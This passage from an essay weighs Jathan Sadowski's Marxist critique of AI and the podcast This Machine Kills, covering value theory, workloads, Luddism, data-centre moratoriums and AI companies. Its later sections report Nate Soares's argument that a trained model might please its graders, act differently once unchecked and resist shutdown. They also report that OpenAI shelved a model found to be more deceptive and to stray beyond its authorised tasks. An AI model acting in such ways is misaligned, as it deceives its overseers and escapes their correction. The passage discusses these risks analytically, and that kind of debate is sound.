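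One very profitable company with hardly any workers would not refute this claim, because its extra profit would last only until its rivals automated too. Suppose every company in a trade needs 10 hours of labour to make one unit, including the hours that went into the machines and materials, and sells it for 10. One company automates and needs only 6 hours. It charges 9, undercutting its rivals, and still gains 3 more than its own 6 hours would justify. When its rivals buy the same machines, competition lowers the price to 6 and the extra gain disappears.

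A company that profits from AI today may be like the one that automated first. Marx expected such companies to do very well for a time, so their profits aren't evidence against his theory. He also thought that competition spreads surplus value across the economy, because owners move their money to wherever the return is highest. This lets a factory with almost no workers earn an ordinary profit from surplus that workers created elsewhere. His theory therefore predicts trouble only when automation has spread through the whole economy.

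Most economists would expect the same prices in the illustration without thinking labour is the source of value. The first company gains because its costs are lower than its rivals', and competition then pushes the price down towards the new cost. A product has a price only if buyers want it and it is scarce. Suppose machines grew, picked and delivered all the apples, and also built and repaired one another. Apples would still have a price as long as land and energy were limited, and the money would go to whoever owned the orchards.

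A Marxist can answer that this income would be rent, because it comes from controlling the land. But the owners would still be living well without employing anyone, which is what they wanted from a perpetual value machine. A Marxist could also answer that people without wages couldn't buy apples. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't prove that such an economy can't exist, since the owners could trade with one another or the government could tax them and give people an income. If "value" means hours of labour, machines can't create it by definition, but that doesn't settle whether owners could get rich without workers.

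Sadowski needed to address this objection because his prediction that the perpetual value machine must fail depends on the answer. It is the clearest example of Forelle's complaint that he doesn't reflect on the weaknesses of Marxist theory.

In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu (2025) defends a Marxist view of automation that depends less on the definition of value. He compares Marx with David Ricardo, the English economist who concluded in his later work that machinery could leave workers permanently unemployed. Marx thought this unlikely under capitalism because displaced workers compete for other jobs and push wages down. Lower wages give companies a reason to hire them and less reason to buy more machines. On this account, AI can replace a great many workers while capitalism continues to depend on cheap labour.

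This version is easier to test than Sadowski's, and it could turn out to be wrong. It assumes that people can always work for less than the machine costs. If an AI system could do nearly any job for less than a person needs to live on, lower wages wouldn't bring the jobs back, and Ricardo would have been closer to the truth. Liu points out that tractors replaced horses on farms while human employment kept growing, and suggests that people are much more versatile than horses. It is unclear how long that advantage will last against AI.

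Liu also notes that automation doesn't always reduce the rate of profit, even in Marx's theory. The automated shirt workshop described earlier made a surplus of $200 on an outlay of $1,000, a return of 20%. If cheaper food and clothes meant its workers could live on $100 instead of $200, the surplus would be $300 on an outlay of $900, or 33%. A rise in profits across the whole economy would therefore not settle the argument either.

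### Harder work and a smaller share

In March 2026 the podcast's hosts discussed two studies of AI and workloads. They wrote "TMK thought validated yet again!" in the episode's notes and added that AI "intensifies and expands labor".

One was *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, which Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye published in Harvard Business Review in February. They followed an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. People who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. For example, product managers and designers began to write code, which engineers then had to check.

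The other study, which the Wall Street Journal reported, used records of about 164,000 workers' computer activity from ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring employees. After workers started using AI, the time they spent on email and messaging more than doubled, while their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%.

The studies support each other, since Ranganathan and Ye show how the extra work arises and ActivTrak finds a similar pattern among far more people. Neither is conclusive. The first study covers a single company, and ActivTrak's software records on-screen activity, not how hard someone is working. People may also have started using AI because they were getting busier.

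Liu quotes Marx's remark that owners get more out of a working day by speeding up the machines and giving each worker more machines to tend. An engineer who supervises several AI agents at once is in much the same situation. The hosts could fairly say that they had expected this. But harder work for the people who keep their jobs doesn't show that AI can't replace the others, and a company might well replace some workers while making the rest work harder.

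Workers' share of American income has also fallen since its peak around 1970, as Sadowski would expect if owners were using machines to keep more for themselves. But the decline began decades before today's AI systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Weaker unions or higher profits in industries that hardly use AI would also lower the share. Todd finds no large effect of AI on employment or economic output so far.

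## What the podcast says about AI companies, AI risk and refusal

### The mechanic and the Luddite

Sadowski wants people to find out what a machine does, as a mechanic would, regardless of what its maker advertises, before they ask the Luddite's questions about it. He thinks companies have made this harder by locking people out of things they own. He gave Hendrix the example of John Deere, whose control of the software locks out farmers who have the skills to repair their tractors. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company over farmers' right to repair in January 2025.

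Sadowski describes the original Luddites as skilled textile workers who chose their targets, and he rejects their reputation for hating technology. He says that if two owners had the same kind of machine side by side, the Luddites would smash the one whose owner was notorious for underpaying people and leave the other alone.

Historians largely agree with Sadowski about Nottinghamshire. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson describes stocking-knitters who broke the frames of employers who cut pay or sold shoddy goods. Knitters had worked on such frames for two centuries, so they weren't objecting to a new invention. Sadowski's example of the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of woollen cloth, is weaker. He says that workers used it for over a century before they turned against it. But Parliament had banned gig mills in the 1550s, and Yorkshire's cloth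 finishers fought them because the machines did their work, so they would probably have objected even if the owners had been generous.

Sadowski says a modern Luddite can refuse to use an AI tool such as Microsoft Copilot at work and explain why. He suggests telling the boss that it makes the work worse, costs too much and brings no return. Those objections would no longer apply if the tool improved, but an employee could still object that it lets managers watch everyone more closely.

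An employee who refuses alone is also easy to replace. Paula Lacey, reviewing *The Mechanic and the Luddite* for the British socialist magazine Red Pepper, doubts that an "individualised and abstract politics of refusal" would be strong enough. A union, such as the Californian health workers' union the hosts interviewed, can do more because it can negotiate limits on AI into a contract.

Sadowski's most forceful example comes from the FTC, which required companies to delete algorithms under Lina Khan. In 2022, the agency ordered the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. Sadowski calls this a Luddite action. The FTC had already used the remedy against the photo app Everalbum before Khan arrived. It also depends on a company having broken the law, so it can't be used against a lawful machine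 that Sadowski thinks should not exist.

### Selling the future

The book's last chapter is about who controls ideas of the future. Sadowski told Hendrix that AI companies benefit from what sociologists call the "business of expectations". They sell a vision as if it had already come true, which gives them time to make the technology work. A manager who believes that AI will soon write every report reorganises the office around it, and using the tool becomes standard practice before anyone checks whether it is any good. Sadowski thought in early 2025 that these habits were still forming, so refusing could still make a difference.

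Sadowski is less clear about what should follow. According to Lacey, the chapter opens with Sadowski admitting that he offers no solutions, and it alludes only vaguely to "smashing". He was a little more specific with Hendrix. He mentioned a crowd that had wrecked and burned a driverless Waymo taxi in the San Francisco area, and said that people could no longer solve such problems by smashing machines, because they are political and need political solutions.

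Critics can help companies promote their visions of the future. Lee Vinsel, an American historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic might respond to a company's claim that its software can read minds by warning that mind-reading is terrifying, when neither has shown that the software works. Sadowski warns against this habit, and Lacey credits him with avoiding it.

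Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*. They describe five "decoys", debates that look like criticism but draw attention away from who is gaining money and power. Two of these are the debates about what AI really is and whether it is inevitable.

By this standard, the hosts of This Machine Kills are sometimes distracted by a decoy themselves. Late in 2024 they criticised the book *AI Snake Oil* for focusing so much on hype that "the hype becomes the only thing that matters"; they wanted to attack the industry's material foundations instead. In August 2025 they devoted an episode to the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, which they took as a sign that the industry was producing "mid" technology.

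### "Prove it"

In May 2026 the hosts released *Seduced by the Slop Tsunami*, an episode of This Machine Kills about people who think chatbots may be conscious. The articles they discussed included one by the biologist Richard Dawkins about his conversations with Claude. The hosts wrote in the episode notes that some people are seduced, some are lying to support the industry, and others are making a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet. They advised listeners to always say "Prove it" before accepting that AI is inevitable or that it can already do what its promoters say.

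This is sensible advice about a product, but it works less well for consciousness, because scientists have no agreed way to test a chatbot for it. People who want to be cautious also have a better argument than the hosts acknowledge. If there is a small chance that a system can suffer, a precaution that takes very little effort or money can be reasonable without proof.

AI developers have now met the hosts' demand on ability in the strictest sense. In November 2026, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimization. The researcher Sophie Huiberts called them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* One solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two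 corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. A program called Lean checked each logical step of that proof, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's claim that it is correct.

These proofs show that AI's abilities are not mostly hype. They are weaker evidence about ordinary office work, where it is often hard to check whether an answer is right, and OpenAI's own figures show that its agents still fail at many research tasks. But a critic who expects the technology to disappoint is now likely to be wrong.

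Some of Sadowski's arguments fail if AI is highly capable. His case against Copilot depends on it working badly, and so does any hope that the industry will collapse by itself. His claims about ownership still hold, and some become more important. A company that owns a system able to do a mathematician's work can charge more for access than the owner of a poor chatbot, and has more power over the people the system might replace. His objection to data extraction also holds, because taking people's writing without consent is no fairer if the resulting model is brilliant. His belief that capital can't escape its need for labour would still depend on Marx's theory of value.

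### Stopping data centres or governing them

The hosts' clearest case of refusal is about AI data centres. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new ones. At least twelve states were considering pauses of their own. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an April 2026 article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, called a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. It argued that a pause meant to stop the concentration of wealth would probably increase it, and that the left should build democratic oversight instead. A freeze on data centres could help Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already own many of them, just as a ban on new housing lets existing landlords charge more. This should worry Sadowski in particular,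 because those companies would be collecting more rent. Companies might also build in poorer countries, where residents have less power to object.

The hosts of This Machine Kills answered on 29 April with *The Anti-Anti-Anti-Data-Centers Social Club*, the first of three episodes on the subject. They called the choice between pausing and governing a false one. They also objected that critics of moratoriums treat refusal as illegitimate from the start, and give up more to corporate power than they gain for the left. In the second episode they discussed reporting from places where developers and officials had rushed projects through and ignored residents. In August they added pollution to their case, citing reports that companies were developing more than 120 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants for American data centres.

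Jacobin also published the opposite view in *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), which presents a moratorium as the only leverage people have to force democratic control over AI. It describes conservative farmers in Michigan and suburban homeowners in Missouri on the same side, a coalition the left has long wanted.

Events since April support the hosts' argument about the false choice. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), a free-market commentary, reports that Texas froze approvals for data centres seeking grid connections until the state finishes an audit. New York put a one-year pause on permits for the largest facilities. Both states are using the pause to decide what to do next. Pennsylvania tried standards without a pause, offering faster permits and tax incentives to developers who met them. Its House voted 134–68 to write the standards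 into law, but the Senate didn't act.

Local opponents have also blocked or delayed dozens of data centre projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* counts at least 100 localities that have approved pauses. It accepts that a pause can give a community time to negotiate benefits or decide whether it wants a data centre at all, but argues that a pause doesn't replace oversight.

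The disagreement is about whether pauses lead to rules. The end of New York's one-year moratorium will be a good test. The moratorium will have worked as leverage if the state has enforceable limits on power and water use by then, but the April article's argument will look stronger if the state just starts issuing permits again.

### Socialists who want to use AI

Other writers on the left think both refusing AI and regulating it concede too much. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* argues that socialists have treated technology as a set of neutral tools that better institutions could take over and put to better use. It mainly criticizes Aaron Benanav, a repeat guest on the podcast, whose essays on life after capitalism the hosts called "magisterial". Benanav wants democratic boards to direct investment according to several goals, such as free time, care and ecological limits, instead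 of profit alone.

The essay objects that people can't settle their values first and then apply them to AI, because using AI changes what they value. Teachers, for example, learn what they consider cheating partly by seeing what students do with chatbots. The essay therefore recommends large-scale experiments. A city might run an open model trained on public documents under rules set by residents, or archivists might build a model for endangered languages. The essay argues that people who only refuse AI leave companies to discover what it is good for.

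The recent mathematical results strengthen this argument, since people who stay away from AI give up more as it becomes more capable. It is harder to say whether a city could run useful AI without depending on the companies it wants to escape. It could hardly afford to train a leading model, but it could download one from a developer such as China's DeepSeek. The hosts of This Machine Kills discussed DeepSeek in January 2025 and agreed that it challenged the industry's economics, but doubted that it solved AI's social or political problems. Early in 2026 they also interviewed the security expert Bruce Schneier about ways to use AI to strengthen democracy.

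### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The hosts took a harder line on AI companies that present themselves as responsible. *The Shinji Problem*, an episode of This Machine Kills from 3 March 2026, was about a dispute over military contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The hosts argued that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what AI can currently do, not about the ethics of AI weapons. They warned listeners not to see Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as "a righteous purveyor of resistance tech".

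They were right about the weapons. In a statement that February, Amodei said current systems weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. But he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that a more accurate system wouldn't resolve.

Later in March, the hosts discussed a Washington Post article about the war in Iran that gave better evidence for their suspicion. It reported that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank targets for missile strikes. Anthropic's two restrictions didn't prevent this use.

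### Loss of control

Many AI safety researchers worry most that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than humans. The hosts of This Machine Kills write little about this. The phrase "existential risk" doesn't appear in the podcast's notes from November 2024 to June 2026, or in the notes to the five episodes released between 24 July and 22 August 2026. The hosts may have said more on the recordings.

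Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have funded much AI safety research, come up once, in the notes to This Machine Kills' *DC3* (2026). The hosts accuse them of treating data-centre projects "like they are just 4X strategy games", a type of computer game about building empires. The hosts are criticising an attitude there and don't address the argument about AI risk.

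The podcast comes closest to addressing AI risk in two interviews from 2025. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed what AI cannot do "despite claims by boosters and doomers alike". Hagen Blix, co-author of *Why We Fear AI*, offered a Marxist explanation of the fear. In his account, capital already seems to people like a force that moves on its own, and a chatbot produces text that seems to have no author, so they see something to fear and worship. This may explain why some people are afraid, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

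Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the opposing case. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he discusses how hard it is to predict systems that developers have "grown" rather than "crafted". Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model gives good answers, but they don't write its aims directly. One model might learn to be honest and another to please whoever is marking it. Both would pass a test in which the markers can check every answer, but they would behave differently once people could no longer check. A capable enough system with the wrong aim would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't pursue that aim afterwards.

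The problem doesn't depend on who owns the system, so a workers' cooperative that trained the same model the same way would face it too. Sadowski could reply that ownership affects how much risk a developer takes, since a company that fears its rivals has a reason to hurry. That is true, but a developer with plenty of time would still need to learn how to control the system.

The two camps already support some of the same policies. In CounterPunch's *We Need a Federal Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (2026), Sanders, the moratorium's sponsor, bases his case partly on land, water and electricity costs and partly on experts' fear that AI could escape human control. The hosts also defend the moratorium, but they hardly discuss the danger of losing control of AI.

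### Whether safety is marketing

Vertesi and colleagues call safety another decoy. They argue that companies use talk of existential risk to present themselves as best placed to prevent it, while they keep building tools that increase inequality and harm vulnerable people. They interpret requests for regulation similarly. In their view, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license AI developers, he was asking for rules that his company could help write and that newcomers might struggle to meet.

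The suspicion is reasonable, but almost anything can confirm it. A company that neglects safety looks reckless, and one that spends money on it looks as if it is creating a distraction. Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than what its executives say.

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Shelving a model during a close race with rivals is hard to explain as marketing alone, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason,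 since customers don't want a model that deceives them. The test results also give some support to Soares, because the model OpenAI trained behaved in ways the company didn't want.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is harder to judge. Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

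A delay can be costly to one company and still do little for everyone else, so the small effect doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. It would hardly surprise Sadowski, because he expects competition to overpower good intentions. Safety researchers can similarly conclude that gaining more than a few days would take a limit that also binds Anthropic's rivals.
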